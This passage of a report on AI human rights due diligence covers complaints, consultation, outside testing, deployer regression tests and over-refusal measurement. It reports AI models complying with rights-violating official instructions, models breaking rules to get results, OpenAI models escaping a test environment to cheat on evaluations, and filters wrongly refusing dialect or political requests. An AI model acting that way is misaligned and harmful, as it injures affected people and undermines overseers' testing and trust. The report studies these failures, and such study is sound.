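| Rights-compatible | Outcomes and remedies accord with human rights | Does accepting a remedy oblige a victim to stay silent? |
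| A source of continuous learning | The company uses complaints to prevent further harm | Which mitigation changed this year because of a complaint? |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | The company consults the people it serves and seeks agreed solutions | Did victims of image abuse help to design the form? |

A report button that only triggers an automatic reply fails most of these tests. The commentary to Principle 31 adds that a company cannot legitimately act alone in deciding a complaint against it. If the two sides cannot agree, an independent third party should decide.

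### Consultation that can change a decision

Complaints arrive after the harm. Consulting affected people can give a company the same knowledge earlier, but this helps only if the company can still change its plans. Suppose a company wants victims of fabricated nudes to send a passport scan before it removes a picture, so that strangers cannot have other people's pictures taken down. A survivors' group replies that few victims would send a passport to the company whose tool made the picture, and suggests that a helpline could vouch for them instead. The company could build and test that alternative if it heard the suggestion three months before launch, but with only a week left it would probably keep the passport rule.

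At the start of a consultation, the company should state which decision is open, who will make it and which findings would delay the launch. It should pay participants, translate the material and let them talk without staff in the room. Afterwards, it should tell them what it changed and why it rejected their other suggestions. If direct consultation is impossible, for instance because it would put people in danger, the UN Guiding Principles suggest consulting independent experts, including human rights defenders.

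Timing was also a concern at a UN side event in Geneva in July 2026. Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* summarises the panellists' view that most AI products in African, Asian and Latin American markets come from elsewhere and do not fit local regulation, data or labour markets. Companies then treat due diligence as a compliance exercise and finish it before the product reaches these markets. Pria Chetty, the organisation's head, said that a product can comply fully where it is designed and still fail the community that receives it. She proposed writing human rights obligations into the technical specifications that product teams already produce, so that the obligations still apply when the product enters other markets.

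AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, make it harder for affected people to give evidence. *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments* (Yang, 2026) summarises a discussion of this problem held by the Global Network Initiative, a membership organisation concerned with technology, privacy and free expression. Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law explained that agents share data between services and delegate tasks to other agents. A person who lets an agent read her calendar has not necessarily agreed to what a second agent does with her medical appointments. She may not discover any resulting harm, or may be unable to document or contest it if she does.

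An agent's memory adds to the problem because it lets the agent combine scattered details into a profile over time. Yang cites research in which language models inferred location, income and sex from anonymised Reddit profiles with up to 85 percent accuracy. A company that waits for complaints about such inferences will receive very few, so Wisniak argued for looking for the harm in advance, sector by sector. Policing and immigration enforcement stood out because the most autonomous uses there tend to target the people least able to push back. She was particularly worried about systems combining predictive targeting, biometric matching and case management.

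Wisniak also said that mitigation must centre on marginalised communities and on the Global Majority, the people of Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions who make up most of humanity. She thinks the leading AI companies often overlook them, at a time when civic space is shrinking and authoritarianism is rising. These are specialists' judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that a local group may take a serious risk by criticising a police system. The company therefore needs to ask the group what protection it wants before inviting it to a meeting.

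### Tests by researchers, journalists and campaign groups

Outsiders can test a product without an invitation. Academic researchers usually publish their prompts and scoring rules, which lets others repeat the test, but the developer may have replaced the model by the time the paper appears. Journalists can interview victims, obtain internal documents and follow a case from the chatbot conversation to court. The Pulitzer Center's account of OpenAI's overstretched review team described a failure that testing the model with prompts would not have revealed. However, reporters choose striking cases, so their stories are better evidence that a harm occurs than of how often it occurs.

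Campaign groups often know the affected people and can return to the same product for years. They also have a cause to promote, which may influence their choice of scenarios, so readers should look for the sampling method. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, for example, based its estimate for Grok on a random sample.

Very few outsiders can see a company's live traffic, so these tests rarely show how common a problem is. Many outsiders also test the model without the software that surrounds it in a product. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face warned in October that this software can change the results considerably, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She added that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which many developers keep secret.

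Outsiders are most useful for trying situations the developer did not consider. Raman and colleagues found that guardrails were brittle in new uses, and gave examples of threats to the rights to asylum and equal treatment.

#### The Aithos study

In 2026 the nonprofit Aithos gave eight scenarios to seven models: Claude, ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini, DeepSeek, Mistral and Kimi. *Nieuw onderzoek laat zien* (2026), by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, describes three. In one, the model was told to remove all children with a Muslim background from mainstream schools under a new government policy. In another, modelled on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, it was told to reclaim benefits from people rated as likely fraudsters because of their low income, migration background and dual nationality. In the third, a woman needed her residential community's permission to go to hospital for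 a medically necessary abortion.

No model refused every harmful request. Claude refused 96 percent of them and Mistral 11 percent. Some models identified the harm but still complied. In the abortion scenario, ChatGPT's answer called the procedure unjustified on the basis of made-up rules, Mistral overrode the doctor's judgement, and Gemini refused and referred the case to a health ethics panel.

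These results show that widely used models will sometimes help to violate rights when an instruction looks official, and the gap between 96 and 11 percent is too wide to ignore. But the percentages describe only eight situations, which Aithos chose. Running each scenario once could only produce multiples of 12.5 percent, so the figures imply repeated runs or finer scoring. Repeating a scenario doesn't add new situations, however. A deployer would also need to know whether Mistral's 11 percent means that it nearly always refused one scenario and accepted the other seven, or that it occasionally refused all eight.

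A refusal rate for harmful requests also doesn't measure how often a model refuses lawful ones. One of Gemini's remarks was that carrying out the request would "simulate" serious real-world harm, so it may have treated the scenario as an exercise. Bits of Freedom gives no model versions, so a company could not use these percentages as a baseline for an update.

#### Comparing successive models

For that purpose, testers have to give the old and new versions the same prompts. The benchmark of outcome-driven constraint violations did this with 40 scenarios and found the sharp rise in Grok's violations described earlier. Harder prompts cannot explain the rise, because both versions got the same ones. The benchmark cannot show what in the new version caused it, or whether a deployer's own filter would have stopped the violations. Its scenarios test whether a model breaks rules to get results,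 so a model could improve on them and still treat benefit claimants unfairly.

Repeated public tests lose value once developers have trained on the scenarios, whether deliberately or by accidentally scraping them. Testers can keep some scenarios private, but readers then have to trust the testers.

LARA, a test by Aithos, checks AI behaviour against EU law. Anyone can read the transcripts, verify the judgements and rerun the tests. Aithos argues that patients, tenants, employees and customers are often best placed to evaluate the systems that affect them, and it plans to let anyone submit a scenario. A tenants' association could then test a letting agent's chatbot with the questions its members ask, and a company could rerun those questions after each update.

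### Incident databases

Incident databases collect reports of harm involving AI systems from many companies. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and its editors group reports of the same event into one incident. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor finds incidents by automatically scanning the news. A hospital planning a chatbot can search both sources for failures of similar products and turn those failures into test cases.

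The number of entries is a poor measure of harm, largely because both databases rely on what the press covers. Suppose the same harm affects 500 people in each of two countries, and journalists report 1 case in 50 in the first and 1 in 1,000 in the second. The first country will have about ten entries and the second probably one or none. Famous companies and dramatic events attract more coverage than a small lender that quietly turns people away. Entries may increase because reporters have become more interested in AI, and some entries repeat accusations that later prove false. The databases also don't record how many people used each product safely, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

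Early descriptions of an incident can also hide its cause. In 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get data for cheating on evaluations. Domino and Weedon note that early news reports described a "rogue" agent and "out-of-control AI", whereas an independent investigation detailed several human design decisions that contributed. A company using a database entry based on the early reports would consider retraining its model, while one using the investigation would also check how its staff set up tests.

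### Assessors inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work on their premises in late 2026. Such assessors can examine evidence that other outsiders never see, but the company controls much of what they may publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. EconoTimes reports that six METR staff can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, covering four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms.

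| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data, records and researchers | A handful of models, selected evaluations and transcripts |
| Who may redact | Anthropic | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for non-public information |
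| Other limits | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say | No published results on internal-only models |
| What the assessor may disclose | Whether findings depended significantly on redacted material | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

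Redaction has already greatly limited what readers can check in an outside assessment. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic may redact only predefined categories of sensitive information, but decides what falls within them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a right to redact any non-public information in the post. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers know the evidence is missing but have to trust METR's reading of it.

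Transluce will give its unredacted findings, including any withheld from the public, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access, but pays only for computing costs, equipment and workspace in the six-week pilot.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce states that its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said employees help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak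 to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

The assignments mostly concern whether models deceive, evade monitoring or speed up AI research. None described here covers complaints or counts harm to people once a model is in use. An assessor with similar access could count a company's prevalence sample again, or follow 20 complaints through its files to see whether any led the company to change a mitigation.

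## Testing by deployers that do not control the model

A hospital, bank, council or school that buys a generative AI system has far less access to the model than evaluators such as METR or Apollo do. But it has real cases and staff who can recognise a good answer, which is enough to check whether the mitigations work in its own setting.

Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant that drafts replies to patients' messages, and a nurse checks each draft before it goes out. The hospital writes the assistant's standing instructions, chooses which documents it may search, sets whatever filters the supplier offers, trains the nurses and signs the contract. It cannot see how the supplier trained the model, or search the supplier's logs for similar failures at other hospitals.

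A deployer also cannot stop the supplier from changing the model, sometimes without notice. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite faults at Anthropic in 2025, when routing errors affected up to 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 although the interface customers use had not changed. In their own small trial, Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but its version the next day failed a check for safe encoding. They suspect the model had changed without notice, but a single failure could also be due to chance.

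### Building a test suite

Chishti and colleagues propose that deployers write down what the system must do, group their test cases by risk, and hold back any update that breaks a group's rule. For the hospital, the work could go like this:

1. Collect cases from real work. The hospital takes 400 past messages and removes personal details. Most should reflect the ordinary mix, but dangerous messages need extra places, because a random 400 might contain one mention of chest pain or none. It adds messages in the other languages its patients write, and the cases behind past complaints.
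2. Decide what counts as a pass before anyone sees a draft. A reply about chest pain must tell the patient to call an ambulance and must alert a nurse. All 30 emergency cases have to pass, while 95 percent may be enough for questions about parking.
3. Record the results at adoption. The hospital keeps the full text of every draft, with the date, model name, instructions, documents and filter settings. If it kept only the scores, it could not grade the old drafts again after a change of grader.
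4. Rerun the suite whenever something changes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists a new supplier or model version, new instructions, a change in how the system ranks documents, and a major update to the documents themselves. Because some changes arrive unannounced, the hospital also needs a schedule, perhaps the emergency cases every week and the full suite every month.
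5. Compare each case with its earlier result, and stay on the old version, if the supplier still offers it, until someone has reviewed the differences.

Chishti and colleagues set their own thresholds by intuition, and they know of no established way to tell whether a test suite covers enough of what matters. A fixed suite also becomes outdated as patients ask about new things. The hospital should add cases every few months but report the old and new ones separately, so that it can still make the original comparison.

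### Comparing two versions case by case

The supplier now announces a new version. At adoption, 372 of the 400 cases passed, and with the new version 364 pass. The pass rate has fallen from 93 to 91 percent, which looks like a small drop.

| | Passes now | Fails now | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed at adoption | 360 | 12 | 372 |
| Failed at adoption | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| Total | 364 | 36 | 400 |

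The 384 cases with the same verdict both times cannot show which version is better. All the information about that is in the 16 cases that changed. If the two versions were equally good, a changed case would be as likely to have improved as to have worsened, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, is

> p = 2 × [C(16,0) + C(16,1) + C(16,2) + C(16,3) + C(16,4)] ÷ 2¹⁶ = 2 × 2,517 ÷ 65,536 ≈ 0.08

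where C(16,*k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* cases out of 16. Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test. A test that ignored the pairing and compared only the totals, 372 and 364, would give a p of about 0.30.

The same net loss of eight cases can also come from very different changes. If eight cases had worsened and none had improved, p would be about 0.008. If 58 had worsened and 50 had improved, p would be about 0.5, but more than a quarter of the hospital's cases would now get a different verdict.

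The hospital should not accept the new version just because a p-value of 0.08 is above the usual limit of 0.05. That limit is meant to reduce the risk of reporting a difference that does not exist, but missing a real decline is usually worse for a hospital. Someone should first read the 12 new failures. If one of them is a chest-pain message that no longer reaches a nurse, the rule for emergency cases blocks the update regardless of the p-value. If nine of the 12 are in Polish, the hospital should write 50 new Polish cases and run them on both versions, because a pattern found in 12 cases may be due to chance.

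Real updates do mix gains and losses in this way. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 public test questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse if its pass rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on an instruction-following test rose by 1.9 points, but the newer model did reliably worse on 8.3 percent of the questions. Xu and Wu picked tests that the models neither always passed nor always failed, so results on a deployer's own cases may change less.

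Their data also show that a single run reveals little. When they drew one answer per question from each model, 175 comparisons went from right to wrong, but only 87 were reliable declines. At that rate, about six of the hospital's 12 new failures would be real. Of the 202 reliable declines in the full data, 105 showed no change in the single run. The hospital should therefore run each case several times, and the same number of times on each version. If it ran each case once on the old version and five times on the new one, and counted a case as failed if any run failed, an unchanged system would look worse because each case would have more chances to fail.

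*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signs that predict which cases will get worse after a model update, such as how narrowly the model preferred its answer, and found none that works everywhere. Many of these signs also require access to the model's internal values, which a deployer does not have. This makes it hard for a deployer to save effort by rerunning only the cases most likely to get worse.

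Some failures are only in the format. On the same instruction-following test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below when the marking ignored small differences in format. Such failures can still matter, depending on how the output is used. If the hospital's software looks for the word "urgent" on the first line and the new version opens with a greeting, the message may stay in the ordinary queue.

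### Why the supplier's results may not apply

A supplier tests the model it sells, but deployers often customise it. They may fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples) or let it look things up in their documents. Either change can weaken the model's safeguards, even when the added material is harmless.

*SafeTune* (2026) fine-tuned four open models on harmless data from up to five fields. Of the 16 resulting models, 15 refused harmful requests less often than the originals. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average refusal rate fell by 23.8 percentage points after training on medical data and by 28.4 after training on legal data, but by only 2.8 after training on mathematical data. Larger models can be affected at least as much. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical test, fine-tuning for medicine lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's safety score by about 20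 percent and a 32-billion-parameter model's by about 24 percent.

English tests can also miss the damage. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained small open models on 1,000 harmless examples in each of nine languages. One Gemma model complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after it was trained in that language. Versions of that model trained in languages other than English generally complied less often than before when tested in English, so a school in Lisbon that repeated only the English test would have seen an improvement.

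Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards in a language even when the training data leaves that language out. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuned a small model on harmless English, Korean and Chinese instructions. An automatic grader then flagged 17.9 percent of its Korean answers to harmful prompts, up from 5.2 percent, with no detectable change in English. When they repeated the training without the Korean examples, the Korean figure was still about 18 percent. Three native speakers, who did not know which model had written which answer, confirmed the rise but found it only 40 to 75 percent as large as the grader had. Part of the rise the grader measured was due to the new style of the answers, since it also flagged more replies to harmless questions.

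How much harm a study finds from customising a model depends heavily on the test it uses. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that unsafe responses rose from 1.6 percent in a Llama model to 61.2 percent in UltraMedical, a medical version of it, but only to 4.8 percent in another medical version. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) instead found that UltraMedical's training consistently improved safety, while three other medical model families became less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of benchmark can change the conclusion, and that graders are unreliable on the incoherent text that fine-tuned models sometimes produce. A deployer therefore has to run its own cases before and after customising a model,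 because it cannot look up the effect in the literature.

Connecting a model to documents is more common than fine-tuning and can lead to unsafe answers, though it seems safer because the model itself stays the same. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) found that even a safe model with safe documents can produce unsafe answers. To separate the possible causes, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on harmful questions with no documents, with a document that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic, and with unrelated documents. Gemma answered 25.7 percent of the questions correctly without documents and 74.9 percent with a document that contained the answer. Documents on the same topic without the answer made some models less safe and had little effect on others, while unrelated documents made all of them safer.

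The main danger lies in what the library contains. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used Wikipedia and left out privacy, which is the larger worry for many deployers. A council that connects its housing files to an assistant has to test whether one tenant can get it to reveal another tenant's arrears.

### Testing the human reviewers

Many deployers rely on a person to catch what the safeguards miss. This human oversight is also a mitigation, and Walter (2023) argues that nobody should rely on it if tests show that it fails to prevent harm.

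The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran such a test on discrimination, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In 2023, the researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from every pair for a job or a loan. 460 participants decided alone, 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers told people in the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how an applicant they chose had performed in a real task.

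The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women and Germans. Those who used the fair AI showed no preference for women but were still biased over nationality. Those who used the generic AI were biased against women and Italians.

Participants often went against the AI's grades. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. The AI's influence was weak but still enough to reverse the result, and the warning did not prevent this. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

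The AI in this experiment graded applicants but generated no text, and the participants saw six traits instead of a full application. The experiment is good evidence that a human check can fail to stop discrimination, but a bank cannot use it to estimate how often its own staff would fail. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment with a similar outcome, where people picked three of five candidates after seeing simulated AI advice. According to Kaya and Bogers (2026), there are still few comparisons of the fairness of human, AI and combined hiring decisions.

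Review of generated text has a better record, at least in medicine. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. It also warns that omissions may be especially hard to find. In one simulation, clinicians needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft note. At that pace, 100 drafts would take seven and a half hours, and a hospital that allows one minute per draft should not expect the same reduction in errors. Mistakes in drafted replies to patients can also take up doctors' time, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes a study of 146,000 patient conversations.

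Records of edits to AI drafts show which errors reviewers catch. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often correct names, doses and details of tests. But these records don't show errors that reviewers miss, such as a wrong dose that a tired clinician approved.

### Planting errors

The hospital can find out what reviewers miss by planting mistakes in the drafts they check. Over a month, it alters 60 of the drafts in the nurses' queue. Forty contain something false, such as ten times the right dose, and 20 leave out something essential, such as an allergy warning. The nurses know that some drafts will be altered, but not when. After a nurse decides on an altered draft, a program blocks it from being sent, and a colleague promptly sends the patient a correct reply.

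Suppose the nurses catch 36 of the 40 false statements and 6 of the 20 omissions. Their overall catch rate is 70 percent, but it is 90 percent for false statements and only 30 percent for omissions. The hospital can now estimate how many real errors got through:

> missed errors = errors caught ÷ catch rate − errors caught

If the nurses corrected 90 genuine false statements that month, about 10 more reached patients (90 ÷ 0.9 − 90). If they also repaired 15 genuine omissions, about 35 more reached patients (15 ÷ 0.3 − 15). The figure for omissions is rough, because with 20 planted cases the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 percent. Still, the hospital has good reason to focus on omissions. A checklist of the patient's allergies and current medicines beside each draft would probably help more than another reminder to read carefully.

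The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) planted contradictions in research papers, and human raters judged that 34 percent of a sample of these contradictions did not fit the surrounding sentences. Errors that stand out in this way are easier to catch, so they overstate how well reviewers catch real ones. The hospital should therefore plant mistakes that the assistant has actually made.

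The hospital could also have a second AI system check the drafts, and test that system with the same method. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, so an AI checker may miss the same kind of error that the nurses miss. The hospital should also measure false alarms, which Litvak did not, by counting how often a nurse or a program "corrects" a draft that was right.

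*A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* recommends trying message tools first in an isolated environment, where no mistake can reach a patient. Testers can plant errors there too, but nurses who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual, so the results may overstate how many errors they would catch in normal work.

A discriminatory decision may look defensible by itself, so planted errors will not expose discrimination. To test for it, a bank can use the Joint Research Centre's design. The bank gives staff matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name, some with the AI's suggestion and some without, and compares the approval rates. If staff who see the suggestions are no fairer than the AI alone, their review is not protecting applicants from the AI's bias.

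### What the contract should secure

Much of this testing depends on the supplier's cooperation, so a deployer should ask for what its tests require before signing the contract. BSR lists contract terms as one way to exercise leverage, and notes that under the UN Guiding Principles a company without leverage should try to increase it. The OECD's February 2026 guidance, summarised in Freshfields' *OECD Publishes Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), also suggests putting expectations into contracts, sharing information about incidents and having safeguards to pause a system when serious harm is imminent.

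- *Notice of changes.* The supplier announces any change to the model, its built-in instructions or its filters, for example 30 days ahead, and keeps the old version running in the meantime. An urgent security fix may go live at once, with notice the same day. The version name changes whenever the system does.
- *Incident information.* The supplier reports serious failures at other customers within a fixed number of days, in enough detail for the hospital to turn them into test cases.
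- *Test access.* The hospital, or an outside tester it chooses, may send harmful requests without losing its account. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models because their questions would have broken the suppliers' terms of service.
- *A right to leave.* The hospital may suspend the system immediately, end the contract without penalty if the system fails agreed tests, and take its data and test records with it.

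A single school has little chance of negotiating such terms with a large AI company. It may do better by buying jointly with other schools, or through a ministry that already negotiates for them. Where a few suppliers dominate and leaving is not feasible, the OECD guidance encourages companies to report the situation internally, keep monitoring and revisit the decision as circumstances change. A deployer that continues without taking these steps could become a contributor to the harm.

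A deployer also needs enough staff of its own to use its right to leave. If the hospital has cut the team that used to answer messages, it cannot switch the assistant off at short notice, even if the contract allows it. The hospital should keep enough trained people to answer urgent messages by hand, and test this for a day before it has to rely on it.

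## Harms caused by the mitigation itself

A mitigation can itself cause harm, but the tests described so far mostly measure the harm it fails to prevent. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to clean a knife wound because the question mentions a knife, the injured person loses access to information. If a filter treats a dialect or the word "lesbian" as a sign of abuse, it discriminates against the people who use them. An age check collects passport scans or face photos from adults who only want to use a lawful service. Monitoring lets strangers read private conversations, and a mistaken referral to the police can lead officers to visit someone who was writing a crime novel.

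BSR tells practitioners to look for risks that arise from mitigations and to address those risks. It also rules out "offsetting", the idea that a product's benefits can cancel the harm it does to somebody's rights. A filter that stops thousands of threats may be worth keeping, but the company still has to address the harm to people the filter wrongly silences.

### What an average can hide

Over-refusal occurs when a model rejects a harmless request because the request resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. The usual measure is the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the mitigation blocks.

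Suppose a chatbot receives a million harmless requests a month and blocks about 2 percent of them. Speakers of one dialect send 5 percent of the requests. (Figures without a named source are fictional here too.)

| | Harmless requests | Wrongly blocked | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect speakers | 50,000 | 4,000 | 8% |
| Everyone else | 950,000 | 16,150 | 1.7% |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 20,150 | 2.0% |

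The dialect speakers send one request in twenty but receive about one in five of the wrongful blocks. If each request is blocked independently at its group's rate, a dialect speaker who makes ten harmless requests a week has a 57 percent chance of at least one refusal, compared with 16 percent for anyone else. The overall rate can also improve without helping dialect speakers. If the developer cuts the wrongful-block rate for everyone else to 1.2 percent, the overall rate falls to about 1.5 percent, while the rate for dialect speakers stays at 8 percent.

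A random sample is a poor way to find this gap. Among 1,000 harmless requests, only about 50 come from dialect speakers. If the filter blocks 4 of those, the true block rate for dialect speakers could be from about 2 to 19 percent. Testing 1,000 harmless requests in the dialect would narrow the range to about 6 to 10 percent.

### Testing with matched requests

In live traffic, a developer usually doesn't know which users speak which dialect, and finding out would intrude on their privacy. A matched test doesn't require this information. The developer writes pairs of harmless requests that differ in only one respect, such as the dialect, the language, the religion they mention or the country they concern, and compares how often the product blocks each version.

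Suppose dialect speakers rewrite 500 harmless requests the way they would type them to a friend. The filter blocks 40 of the rewritten requests and 10 of the originals, including 5 pairs in which it blocks both versions. That leaves 35 pairs in which it blocks only the dialect version and 5 in which it blocks only the original. As in the comparison of two model versions, only the pairs with different results count, and a split of 35 to 5 is very strong evidence that the dialect affects whether the filter blocks a request.

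The result can depend on details that have nothing to do with the group. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) offered models harmless choices between a sure option and a gamble. On one task, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent when the sure option came first. Two related models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, never refused. A tester who tried only one order would have found either frequent refusals or almost none, so testers need to try several wordings of each request.

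Testers also have to keep harmful requests out of the comparison between groups. Suppose 80 percent of the test prompts about Muslims are hateful, but only 20 percent of those about Buddhists, and a model refuses 90 percent of hateful prompts and 5 percent of harmless ones whichever group they concern. Its overall refusal rate is 73 percent for prompts about Muslims and 22 percent for prompts about Buddhists, although it treats both groups alike. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, correct for this by weighting every group's results as if it had the same mix of hateful and harmless prompts:

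> adjusted refusal rate = (rate on harmless prompts × share of harmless prompts in the whole test) + (rate on hateful prompts × share of hateful prompts in the whole test)

If half of the test prompts are hateful, the figure for both groups is 47.5 percent. To measure only wrongful refusals, it is simpler to compare the groups on harmless prompts.

Harmful requests still belong in a separate part of the test, because a low false positive rate is easy to achieve by blocking nothing. Youden's J combines the two results:

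> J = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared how often 19 models refused biology research prompts. The prompts came in sets of three that shared a task but differed in how risky the biological target was. Refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. The paper also scored how well each model's refusals separated the risk levels, with a score of 0 for a model that refuses everything or nothing. Grok 4.20 scored highest, though it ranked only seventh by how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 percent lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the riskiest prompts.

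Finally, the tester has to decide what counts as a refusal. Weidener and colleagues examined 18 frontier models for this and found that half often hedged but still helped with the riskiest prompts. A yes-or-no count of refusals would miss this behavior. Users who get a partial answer with repeated warnings also lose some of the help they asked for.

### What recent studies found

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is a large matched test. The Board, an expert body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. The models refused 14 percent of requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK or the US, and 34 percent of requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand or Turkey, which punish criticism of the authorities. PBS (2026) reports that Claude would write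 a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III but not against the king of Thailand. International human rights law strongly protects political criticism, and the Board sent its requests from Australia, where the five restrictive governments' laws don't apply.

The automatic graders classified refusals reliably, agreeing with human labels on 97 percent of 390 separately labelled responses. The gap between the two groups of countries is less certain than the study's 13,524 responses suggest, because repeated requests about the same ten places are not independent evidence. The Oversight Board couldn't establish what caused the gap. The models' own explanations don't help, because models sometimes cited a policy against criticising named leaders and then criticised other named leaders. According to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*,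 Claude, Llama and DeepSeek were among the models that drove the gap, and Meta, which funds the Board, had no role in the research.

Refusals also vary with the people a request mentions. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 models that anyone can download, most of them small. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32 percent of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.52 percent of those about Latinos. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on rewriting hateful posts without the hate. They refused between 2.7 and 32.5 percent of the time, most often on a collection of posts that names many social groups. Models may therefore give the least help with hate speech to some of the people who need it most,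 such as moderators of a Muslim community's forum.

Bias against dialects often begins with the people who label the training data. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which models trained on common hate speech collections were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators labelled fewer of them offensive. *Not Safe for All* (2026) found that one filter for image generators flagged harmless prompts in African American English too often, while another missed harmful prompts in the same dialect. Dialect speakers can therefore be both less free to use a product and less protected from abuse, so loosening every filter would not help. The image generators themselves responded similarly across dialects, so developers can concentrate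 their repairs on the text filters.

Wrongful refusal is rare in some fields. For medical questions in nine languages, *HealMed* (2026) found that GPT-4o explicitly refused in 1.5 percent of cases in Swahili, 2 percent in Zulu and none in English. The newer GPT-5.4 refused in 0.06 percent of cases overall, and Gemini-3-Flash in none. These figures are not comparable with the Oversight Board's, because *HealMed* counted a refusal only if the model declined and gave no useful information, whereas the Board also counted limericks that contained no criticism.

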